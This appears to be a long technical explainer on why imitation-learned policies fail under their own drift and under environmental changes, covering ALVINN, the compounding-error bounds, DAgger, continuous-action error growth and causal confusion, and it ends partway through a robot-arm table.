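# Why imitation learning fails under small environmental changes, and how reinforcement learning or several experts can help

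## What is imitation learning, and what counts as a small change?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and video games. Developers also use it when they train language models on answers that people wrote. Its appeal is largely practical. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it is often simple to demonstrate a behaviour such as grasping an object, but hard to write a numerical score that would produce it.

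A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that a system can perform well under the conditions of its recordings but fail when someone turns the camera a little, the floor is more slippery, or the task starts from an unusual position. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system practises and collects rewards. The other is training it on demonstrations from more than one expert.

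### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a person drives along a motorway for a few hours while a computer logs the camera images and the steering wheel's angle. The computer must then learn to steer by itself, while someone else handles the speed.

The *state* is everything about the car and the road that affects what happens next, including the distance from the centre of the lane, the heading, the speed, the curve ahead and the grip of the tyres. The computer has no direct access to most of this. Its *observation* is a camera image, which shows the lane markings but not the grip. The *action* is a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that maps an observation to a probability for each possible action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) follows a common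 convention and uses s even where the policy receives only an observation.

The *dynamics* describe how the next state depends on the current state and the action. For example, where the car will be a moment from now depends on its speed, its grip and the steering angle. Because gusts and bumps also affect the car, the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state, written p(s′ | s, a).

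The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in the task. At 20 steering decisions a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, say 1 if the car is inside its lane and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over the drive, so a faultless minute has a return of 1,200. Many RL algorithms also *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 10.

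The person at the wheel is the *expert*, and each logged drive, a sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them, is a *demonstration*. The expert could also be a scripted controller or a previously trained policy, and it need not be skilled. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, and they measure the learner by the expert's expected return minus the learner's. By that measure, a copy of a driver who hugs the left-hand line succeeds if it achieves at least the same expected return as that driver. In their setting, the learner never sees rewards, which are used only for evaluation.

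### Two objectives, two sets of states

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem, with the observation as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and it needs no further driving. Its objective, next to that of RL, is:

- Behavioural cloning: maximise the average of log π(a | s), over the pairs (s, a) in the expert's drives.
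- Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, over drives that the policy π makes itself.

The logarithm is higher when the policy gave the expert's action a higher probability. If the expert steered two degrees to the left and the policy had given that action a probability of 0.8, the pair contributes −0.22 to the objective. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes −2.30. If the policy outputs a single steering angle instead of probabilities, developers usually minimise the squared difference from the expert's angle. Applying the same objective to a model that has already had its general training is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).

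The cloning objective measures agreement with the expert, while the RL objective measures results. They also average over different states, and this difference matters more for what follows. The cloning objective uses the states that the expert's driving produced, which are fixed once the recording stops. The RL objective uses the states that the policy's own steering produces, which change every time training alters the policy. If the expert never drove half a metre to the left of centre, the cloning objective places no constraint on what the policy does there.

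So a policy can score well at cloning and still drive badly, as tests on driving systems show. Engineers can test a driving policy in *open loop*, by comparing its predictions with a recorded drive, which the predictions don't affect, or in *closed loop*, by letting the predictions control the car. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports both tests for a basic imitation model and a fuller one whose training included artificially disturbed trajectories. The basic model made fewer errors in open loop but drove far worse in closed loop, where it tended to veer off. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports a more recent example from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A longer run of pure imitation gave the lowest open-loop error among the related variants, but it also added the most simulated drives that scored zero through the car's own fault. The difference in overall score was too small to resolve,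 so this evidence is weaker than the *ChauffeurNet* result, though it supports the same conclusion.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered the problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. In *ALVINN*, he reported training the first version on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, because real ones were laborious to collect and changing the camera's orientation would have required a whole new set. He was already considering whether to train on a human's driving instead, but recognised that the network would also need examples of how to get back to the centre of the road after a mistake.

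In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a person driving the van for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of recovering after drifting away from it. Better drivers would provide fewer such examples. Repeated examples from a long straight stretch could also make the network forget what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead.

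Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres out of place. It also corrected the human's steering direction to match each of the 14 shifted images. To deal with repetition, he kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at each update, including the ten whose steering directions the network already predicted best. The resulting network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

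Current systems still need the same supplement. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trains a steering policy on its own driving, inside a simulator built from recordings of human drivers, and the policy has gone into real driver-assistance products. In *LaWanle* (2026), an openpilot model of 382 million parameters drives through 719 simulated scenes, and for each state it reaches, a program with access to the map provides a path back to the lane as the label. Some of the training near junctions also deliberately pushes the car off course, by 0.5 to 2 metres, which is close to Pomerleau's distances, or by 2 to 15 degrees.

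### Policy-induced shift and environment shift

The lack of recovery examples would have hurt ALVINN even on the road where the human had driven. Pomerleau also reports a failure caused by a change in the road itself. When he trained the network on artificial roads that curved less than the test road, it performed poorly on sharp curves, even if it had made no steering error beforehand.

*Policy-induced shift* occurs when the learner's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment. The lane-keeping car drifts a little, gets a view of the road that the expert never had, and steers worse as a result, so small errors can compound. *Environment shift* means that the environment at deployment differs from the one in the demonstrations. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) uses "distributional shift" for the gap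 between the expert's states and the learner's, and Santana uses "covariate shift" for much the same thing, while other authors apply both terms to a changed environment. The term "policy-induced distribution shift" appears in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026).

A car that starts its drive a metre to the left of centre is in the same position as one that has drifted there, so examples of recovery help with both. They help much less on ice, where the recorded steering angles no longer have the same effect.

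*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four parts of an environment that can shift: its dynamics, its distribution of starting states, the function that turns states into observations (its appearance), and its reward function (the task rules).

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) illustrates a change of dynamics with a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then has to drive in a blizzard, where a normal turn of the wheel may end in a crash. A blizzard also cuts visibility, so the example mixes a change of dynamics with a change of appearance. A patch of clear ice would change only the dynamics. The paper's formal definition of a dynamics shift also covers changes to the starting state, but separating the two is useful because the starting state can change while the physics stays the same.

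*IQ-Learn* (2021) tests imitation learning with a changed starting state. The task is a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft that normally appears near the top centre of the screen. The experimenters moved it to the top left but kept the demonstrations from the normal game. Their imitation algorithm did not learn to recover from the demonstrations alone, but when it could also practise in the altered game, it learned to fly sideways to the centre and then land as the expert did.

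A change of appearance affects what the camera records but not the physical situation. For example, the lane-keeping car might get a new camera bracket that points the camera slightly to one side. A change of task rules affects what counts as success. If the authorities reserve the car's usual lane for buses, the road and the car behave as before, but the policy still copies a driver who used that lane when it was allowed.

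Knowing which of these four kinds a change is does not tell us whether the correct action also changes. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) base their classification on this question in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They call a change visual if it alters the initial camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently, and one change can be several of these at once. Turning the camera is only a visual change, because the old motion is still correct and the network has to produce it from different images. Making an object heavier without altering its appearance is only a behavioural change, since the motion has to change. Success with visual changes does not imply success with behavioural ones, or the reverse, so the *Physical AI* survey recommends testing them separately, first varying light and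 texture under fixed physics and then varying payload or friction.

### Small to whom?

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes variation in an environment with a *context*, a parameter that sets the starting states, the dynamics and the rewards. For the car, the context might be the friction between tyre and road, and one could add the angle of the camera. A change is small in the ordinary sense if the context changes only a little or if a human driver would hardly notice, but neither is a good guide to how a network will respond.

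A small camera rotation can make a policy fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports a test of π₀, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. After training from a single camera position, π₀ completed about 65.3% of tasks in a standard benchmark, but only 6.3% when the camera was rotated by 15 degrees. The robot, the objects and the required movements stayed the same, but the rotation moved nearly every pixel in the image. A network trained from one viewpoint can learn a direct link between image positions and arm movements that holds only for that camera angle. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes the same fault, in which two pictures of the same physical state lead the policy to different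 actions.

A change that looks large to people can also be small for an imitation learner. Early ALVINN drove a test path in sun, cloud, rain and snow, and its artificial training images had covered a wide range of weather and lighting. They had not covered somewhat sharper bends, which any driver would take without thinking. Researchers call test conditions *in-distribution* if they come from the same range as the training conditions and *out-of-distribution* if they do not, so the snow was in-distribution for ALVINN and a sharper bend was out-of-distribution.

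One also cannot measure the size of a change by comparing images. Clear ice on a road may leave the camera image unchanged, and the policy then returns the steering angle it learned for dry tarmac.

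## Why do small copying errors grow over a task?

A policy that copies an expert can fail even on the road where the expert drove, in the same car and the same weather. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a program that learns to predict, from the screen, how a person steers a kart around a track in a video game. The program predicts well, and its errors on held-out recordings are close to its errors on the training recordings, so it has not just memorised its examples. But when the program steers, the kart falls off the track three or four times a lap, and more recordings of the expert do not fix this.

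Each small error moves the kart to a position where the view was rare in training, which makes the next error more likely. The track stays the same throughout, so the change in views comes from the policy's own actions (policy-induced shift).

The feedback can also be more direct. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving policy that receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. If the policy brakes once by mistake, its next input includes that braking, and it brakes again.

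### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon, H. To see why, suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's drives, which is the chance, averaged over the H steps, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in a state the expert reached.

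1. Start the learner and the expert in the same state, and give them the same gusts and bumps. Until the learner first chooses a different action, the two cars pass through identical states. The chance that the first difference comes at a given step is therefore at most the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's drives.
2. Add these chances over all the steps. The chance of any difference during the drive is at most Hε.
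3. After the first difference, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covers, so nothing limits its later errors. At worst it loses every remaining reward, which is at most H.
4. Multiply the two. The learner's expected return is at most Hε × H = H²ε below the expert's.

Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because in some problems the extra loss does grow quadratically, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of ε over H steps then means a rate of Hε at that step, and each error there ruins the whole drive. If the errors are spread evenly, a typical one comes halfway through, and the loss is about half as large.

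Suppose the learner errs at a constant rate while it is still on the expert's path. In one version of the task, a single error makes it fail that step and all later ones, while in the other, each error makes it fail only the step where the error happens.

| Error rate per step | Steps in the task | Average steps lost, no recovery | Average steps lost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
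| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 502 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the chance of getting through step t without an error is 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 63 good steps, so the learner loses about 37. The quadratic growth is clearer at the lower error rate, where doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The last row is the one-minute motorway drive, where a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time would lose more than 40% of the drive if it could never recover.

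A small chance of accidental recovery does not help much. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The example's formula fits a sequence of two symbols, where a second error can cancel the first. At a 1% error rate over 100 items, the formula still gives about 29 mistakes.

### Recoverability

The two right-hand columns of the table differ only in *recoverability*, which measures how much one mistake can reduce the return. Q(s, a) is the expected return if someone takes action a in state s and the expert then finishes the task. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the largest amount by which Q(s, a) can fall below the value of the expert's own action, over all states, actions and steps. A low μ means that recovery is easy. It is 1 with immediate recovery and can be as large as H with no recovery.

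On a wide motorway, a competent driver who finds the car half a metre off centre can correct it within a second or two, so the error affects at most a few dozen time steps, however long the drive. On a cliff road with no barrier, one wrong turn of the wheel can ruin the whole rest of the drive.

Because the definition lets the expert take over, μ depends on the environment and the expert, not on whether the learner can recover. A person could easily have steered the kart back from the edge of the track, but the cloned policy could not, because the person had rarely driven there during the demonstrations. Cloning can therefore have a quadratic loss even when μ is small.

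Ross and colleagues proved that a small μ does help if the learner has a low error rate on the states it reaches in its own drives. If that rate is ε, its loss is at most μHε. Their proof considers a series of drives in which the learner steers for the first t steps and the expert steers for the rest. Increasing t by one gives the learner one more decision. The probability that it gets this decision wrong is its error rate at that step, and a mistake adds at most μ to the loss because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the H increases from t = 0, where the expert does all the driving, to t = H, where the learner does, gives the bound μHε.

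### DAgger

To make few errors in the states it reaches, the learner needs to know what the expert would have done there. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed training a separate policy for each step. The learner drives the first step, then the expert takes over, and the expert's next actions become the training data for the second step's policy. The process repeats for each later step. This works in theory, but a one-minute drive would need 1,200 policies, trained one after another.

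DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, trains a single policy in repeated rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings by ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself. In every state that it reaches, the expert states which action it would have taken, but the learner's action is the one that takes effect.
3. The new pairs of states and expert actions join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
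4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of the track, the next round of training includes the expert's corrections for that area. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what it learned in the middle. Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own states, but uses rewards instead of the expert's labels.

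After enough rounds, at least one of the policies loses at most about μHε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the data pooled across all rounds. That pool contains awkward states that the expert never visited, so this ε may be larger than the one in the quadratic bound. Bagnell says that either the pooled prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner, or some round produces a policy that imitates well. The proof also requires a type of training loss that neural networks generally do not have, though Bagnell reports that the method often works without it.

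Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the kart game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The learner applied a linear formula to an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a policy that kept it from falling at all.

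DAgger was also tested on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each button press. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against one, a position the planner had never been in. With DAgger, the policy reached the same position during training, received the expert's labels for it, and learned to get out.

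A planner can easily supply 5,000 labels a round, but a person's time is more limited. The kart took five steering decisions a second, so 15 laps came to about 50 minutes of labelling. The theory allows for far more, since the number of labelled drives in its general guarantee grows with μ²H². Labelling is also unpleasant because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, the person has to respond quickly and continuously without feeling the effect of their own steering. With a real car, another problem is that a half-trained policy is driving.

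### When the expert has to answer

Spencer and colleagues argue that the need for these queries depends on whether any policy available to the learner can reproduce the expert exactly, and on whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner will reach. They assume unlimited data to separate the growth of errors from a shortage of examples.

If the learner can represent the expert exactly, more data can drive ε towards zero, leaving no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime and recommend plain cloning with a lot of data and a flexible model. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, perhaps because the expert sees something that the learner's camera does not, and the learner also reaches states that the expert never visits. Some error is then unavoidable, and the recordings don't show how to recover from it. In the worst case, the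 quadratic loss is inevitable unless the expert answers queries.

The case between these is called the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Suppose a learner spends 2% of its time half a metre to the left of centre, and the expert only 0.1%. The learner is there 20 times as often. If this ratio is at most C in every state, cloning loses at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. A simulator can remove the factor C without any new labels. The developer runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each state, and weights each recorded example by how many times more often the learner visits that state than the expert does. Training with these weights changes where the learner drives, so the developer has to alternate between updating the weights and the policy. The resulting loss still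 depends on how accurately the developer can estimate the ratios.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are of this middle kind, but they could not confirm it with standard tests. On seven common control benchmarks, they trained a cloned policy on 25 demonstrations from an expert that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The cloned policy scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 at Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and 4,605 against 4,487 at a running task called HalfCheetah. It did worse at a four-legged task, Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely between runs. On most of the tasks, cloning came so close to the expert that the reweighting methods had little room to improve on it. These benchmarks are therefore poor evidence for or against compounding error.

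### Counting drives instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, but ε depends on how many demonstrations the learner has had. Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations instead, and find that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty.

Their result depends on how errors are distributed among drives. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on 1% of the 10,000 steps in 100 recorded drives of 100 steps each. If each drive contains one disagreement, every drive may go wrong. If one drive contains all 100 disagreements, the learner copies the other 99 drives exactly, and the average loss is at most one step per drive. The error rate per step is 1% in both cases, so a bound that uses only this rate has to allow for the worse case.

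Cloning with the logarithmic objective controls the number of bad drives more directly. The sum of log π(a | s) over a drive is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so maximising it fits complete drives. Standard statistical results then bound the chance that a new drive contains any disagreement, and this bound has no factor of H. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same on the learner's drives as on the expert's, and the change of states adds no further penalty.

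For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the loss is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. If there are 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, with a reward of up to 1 at each step and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.5 steps. For 200 steps it is about 17, so the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If success earns a single reward at the end, R is 1 and the horizon drops out entirely. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, and for them the theory replaces the count with another measure of complexity.

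The result rests on several assumptions:

- **The expert is among the candidate policies.** If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at some rate per step, the factor of H can return. This is the same condition that separates the easy regime of Spencer and colleagues from the other two.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** A neural network normally does. If the learner instead keeps a separate table of actions for each step, an example from step 5 teaches it nothing about step 6, and the quantity log |Π| itself grows with H. For that case, Rajaraman and colleagues established in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that a quadratic loss is the best that learning from recordings alone can guarantee.
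- **The dynamics are identical in the demonstrations and the test.** The bound therefore gives no protection against environment shift.

An expert who sometimes acts differently in the same state is harder to copy. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, H², even if the policy uses the same parameters at every step and the learner can query the expert.

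Foster and colleagues also proved that no method with access to the expert, including DAgger, can improve on the bound for every possible set of candidate policies. DAgger can still do better in particular cases, such as a two-step task they construct in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong, query the expert for the next one, and learn only the correction. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it shows an advantage of DAgger that doesn't depend on a long horizon.

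Their experiments varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d and in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each learner had the same network design but started from random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every horizon. If the unscaled loss grew with H², the scaled loss would still rise with H. The Walker2d curves were roughly flat, and the Beamrider results improved slightly with longer tasks, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

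Performance did get worse with length on two other tasks. A small language model got worse at closing a series of brackets in the right order, and a simulated car got slightly worse at avoiding obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both declines to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task grew, and an indirect measure of the networks' complexity is consistent with this. The logarithmic objective may not have been responsible for the good results, since training on the squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the car task.

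### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Copying errors can grow much faster when actions can take any value in a range, as steering angles and motor forces can. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, even in systems that look easy to control.

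The systems are *stable*, which means that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is also smooth, so its action changes gradually as the state changes. The result covers learners whose policies respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose random noise, if they add any, has the same distribution everywhere. For any method that produces such policies from demonstrations, there is a system in the family where the loss over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable copying error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. The result holds even if the method uses rewards recorded with the demonstrations, as long as it cannot try anything out in the environment.

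The proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, forward and sideways. The expert's demonstrations from the relevant region contain only forward movement, and the two systems and their experts behave identically there, but they respond differently to a sideways error.

The learner has to copy the expert's forward behaviour, or it fails at imitation from the start. But in both systems, that behaviour cancels the influence of the forward coordinate on the sideways one. In one of them, this influence was what kept the system stable when nobody controlled it. Once it is gone, the sideways error simply multiplies by a fixed number at each step, and that number depends on how strongly the learner responds to it. Call the strength of the response a. For one choice of the constants in the proof, the multipliers are:

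- In system 1, the error multiplies by 1.5 + a, so it shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5.
- In system 2, it multiplies by a − 0.875, so it shrinks only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875.

These ranges do not overlap. Expert 1 uses a = −1.5, which removes the error in one step in system 1 but multiplies it by −2.375 in system 2. Expert 2 uses a = 0.875, which removes the error in system 2 but amplifies it in system 1. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.31, lets the error grow by 19% per step in both systems. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not copy the expert.

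The learner must first make a small sideways error for the growth to start. Some demonstrations therefore start in another region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate from a limited number of examples. Its mistake there pushes it sideways, and the error then grows. The difficulty comes from having only the expert's own recordings, because one expert label in a sideways state would reveal which system the learner is in. A learner that already knew the dynamics could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

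### Ways around the exponential growth

The proof depends on simple policies and narrow data, so using more complex policies or broader data can help. With *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the state again. During a chunk, a sideways error cannot affect the policy's actions, so the policy cannot amplify it. If the system is stable by itself, the error has time to fade.

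A *diffusion policy* produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, and the spread of its possible actions can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how this kind of randomness can help. Suppose the state doubles at each step, but the learner does not know whether its sign also flips. A policy that pushes by twice the state, left or right at random, cancels the error exactly half the time. Once the error is zero it stays there, so the chance that any error remains halves at every step. In the other half of cases the error grows even faster, so the policy limits the typical error, but large errors remain possible. A diffusion policy could represent this strategy, but there is no proof that training will find it. A deterministic policy can achieve something similar by switching its response abruptly as the error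 changes size, but it is then no longer smooth.

In simulations of the difficult system from the proof, ordinary cloning with a squared-error objective built up large errors. Its validation loss improved during training while its actual performance got worse. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved the results further. Purely random actions beat every learned policy in the long run because the stable system damped their effects. The test was designed to make imitation fail, so this result is no reason to expect random actions to work elsewhere.

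Varied expert data supplies the missing information. If the expert's states vary enough in every direction, for example because random disturbances were added during recording, the demonstrations include sideways errors and the expert's response to them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning then avoids exponential error growth, if the expert keeps the system stable and the copying error is small enough. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served much the same purpose for ALVINN.

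More complicated policies are not enough if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues construct high-dimensional systems of this kind in which the loss can double at every step, up to a ceiling, whatever policy the learner learns from the recordings.

### Why both results can be true

Foster and colleagues measure success by whether the learner chooses exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for a choice between "left" and "right", or between words in a language model's vocabulary, where a good learner can agree with the expert for an entire task. It does not work for steering angles, because a learner that steers 2.001 degrees when the expert steers 2 has copied very well but still chosen a different action. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples to within about 1/n and still never match it exactly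 on a new input. Some disagreement is then certain in every drive, so a bound based on the chance of disagreement gives no useful limit.

Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree would make exact agreement possible again. But rounding introduces a small error at each step, and in the systems Simchowitz and colleagues describe, this error can grow exponentially too.

Results on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, did not get worse over 500 steps. This is consistent with the exponential result, which concerns the worst system in a specially built family. Copying errors may do far less harm in many systems with continuous actions, but a low copying error on recorded data is not enough to identify them.

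## Why does copying one expert not prepare a policy for a changed environment?

The guarantees for behavioural cloning in the previous section hold only if the policy runs in the environment where the expert made the demonstrations. If the dynamics or the scenery change, a policy that reproduces every recorded action can still fail, and more recordings of the same kind may not help.

### States the expert never visited

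Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of one person on dry roads, and its state includes the grip of the tyres. Every state on snow is then new to it. The recordings could have come from either of two drivers who steer identically on dry roads. When the back of the car slides out on snow, driver A turns the wheel into the slide and driver B holds it straight. The learner can't tell which driver it is copying. If it turns the wheel with probability p, it disagrees with A with probability 1 − p and with B with probability p, so it disagrees with at least one of them at least half the time. More recordings on dry roads would not help, because A and B would steer the same way in those too.

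Goel and colleagues point out that if the expert reaches entirely different states in the training and test environments, even infinitely many training demonstrations cannot determine what it would do in the test environment. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that several possible experts fit all the data equally well.

Compounding error starts with the learner's own mistakes, and more demonstrations can make those mistakes rarer. But on snow, the learner is in an unfamiliar state from the first step, even if it has made no mistakes.

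The network still outputs a steering angle there, and the angle may happen to be right. If the expert's steering changes smoothly as grip falls, a policy that continues the dry-road pattern may do well on a slightly damp road. But dry-road recordings contain no evidence that the expert's steering changes this way, so the developer has to assume it. That assumption gets riskier as conditions move further from the recorded ones.

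### Familiar states that need a different action

A change in dynamics can also make the recorded action wrong in a state the expert visited many times. This happens when the policy cannot observe what has changed.

For example, suppose a car approaches a stop line at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road, but only by 4 on a wet one. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 25 metres to stop on the dry road and 50 on the wet one. The expert drove only on dry roads and always started braking hard 30 metres before the line. The policy observes the car's speed and its distance to the line, and it copies the expert perfectly.

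| Where braking starts | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m before the line (the expert's habit) | Stops 5 m before the line | Crosses the line at 46 km/h and stops 20 m past it |
| 55 m before the line | Stops 30 m before the line | Stops 5 m before the line |

The policy makes its mistake on the wet road before the car starts to brake. In every dry-road demonstration, the expert has not yet braked when the car is 50 metres from the line at 20 metres per second, and the policy has correctly learned to do the same. More dry-road recordings would only reinforce this action, which is wrong on the wet road.

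A policy that brakes from 55 metres would be safe on both roads, but the cloning objective penalises it. At 20 decisions a second, the expert makes 25 decisions between 55 and 30 metres, and this policy would choose a different action from the expert's each time.

Once the car is braking, the wet road does affect what the policy observes. At 15 metres from the line, the car is still travelling at 16.7 metres per second, whereas the expert was travelling at 12.6. The expert never produced this combination of speed and distance, so the recordings don't determine the right action. This hardly matters by then, because the brakes are already fully on and the car can no longer stop in time.

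Adding a wet-road sensor would not solve the problem by itself. The sensor would read "dry" in every recording, so a "wet" reading would put the policy in a state the expert never visited.

### Misleading cues

A policy can also fail because it learned to respond to something that merely accompanied the expert's action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrate this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network given the whole camera image can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network given the same image with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

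The recordings alone may not be enough to tell the two rules apart. If the light was on in nearly every image where the driver was braking, "brake when the light is on" fits the data about as well as "brake for pedestrians". It may even fit better, since a light is easier to detect than a pedestrian.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues took tasks that a cloned policy could already learn and added the previous action to its input. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, they added the action as an extra number, while comparison policies received random noise in its place. In three Atari games, they showed the action as a small symbol on the screen, while comparison policies saw the normal screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

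All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. With enough demonstrations, the policies without the extra information came close to the expert's reward. The policies that had it either needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the score in the game.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 versus 0.99. But it covered about half the distance (145 versus 269) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

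The environment stayed the same in these experiments. The link between the previous action and the correct next one broke because the learner was choosing the actions instead of the expert, so the experiments are direct evidence about policy-induced shift. A change in the environment can also break such a link, for example if the bulb behind the dashboard light fails, and later experiments have tested this.

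### Misleading cues in robot policies

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a real robot arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. They fine-tuned π₀, the vision-language-action model from the camera-rotation test, which normally receives the arm's own position as well as camera images. Then they changed the height of the table and ran 30 trials in each condition:

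| What the policy received | 80 cm (training height) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and arm position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and arm position, with the position corrected for the new height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images and arm position, with random height errors of up to 5 cm | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

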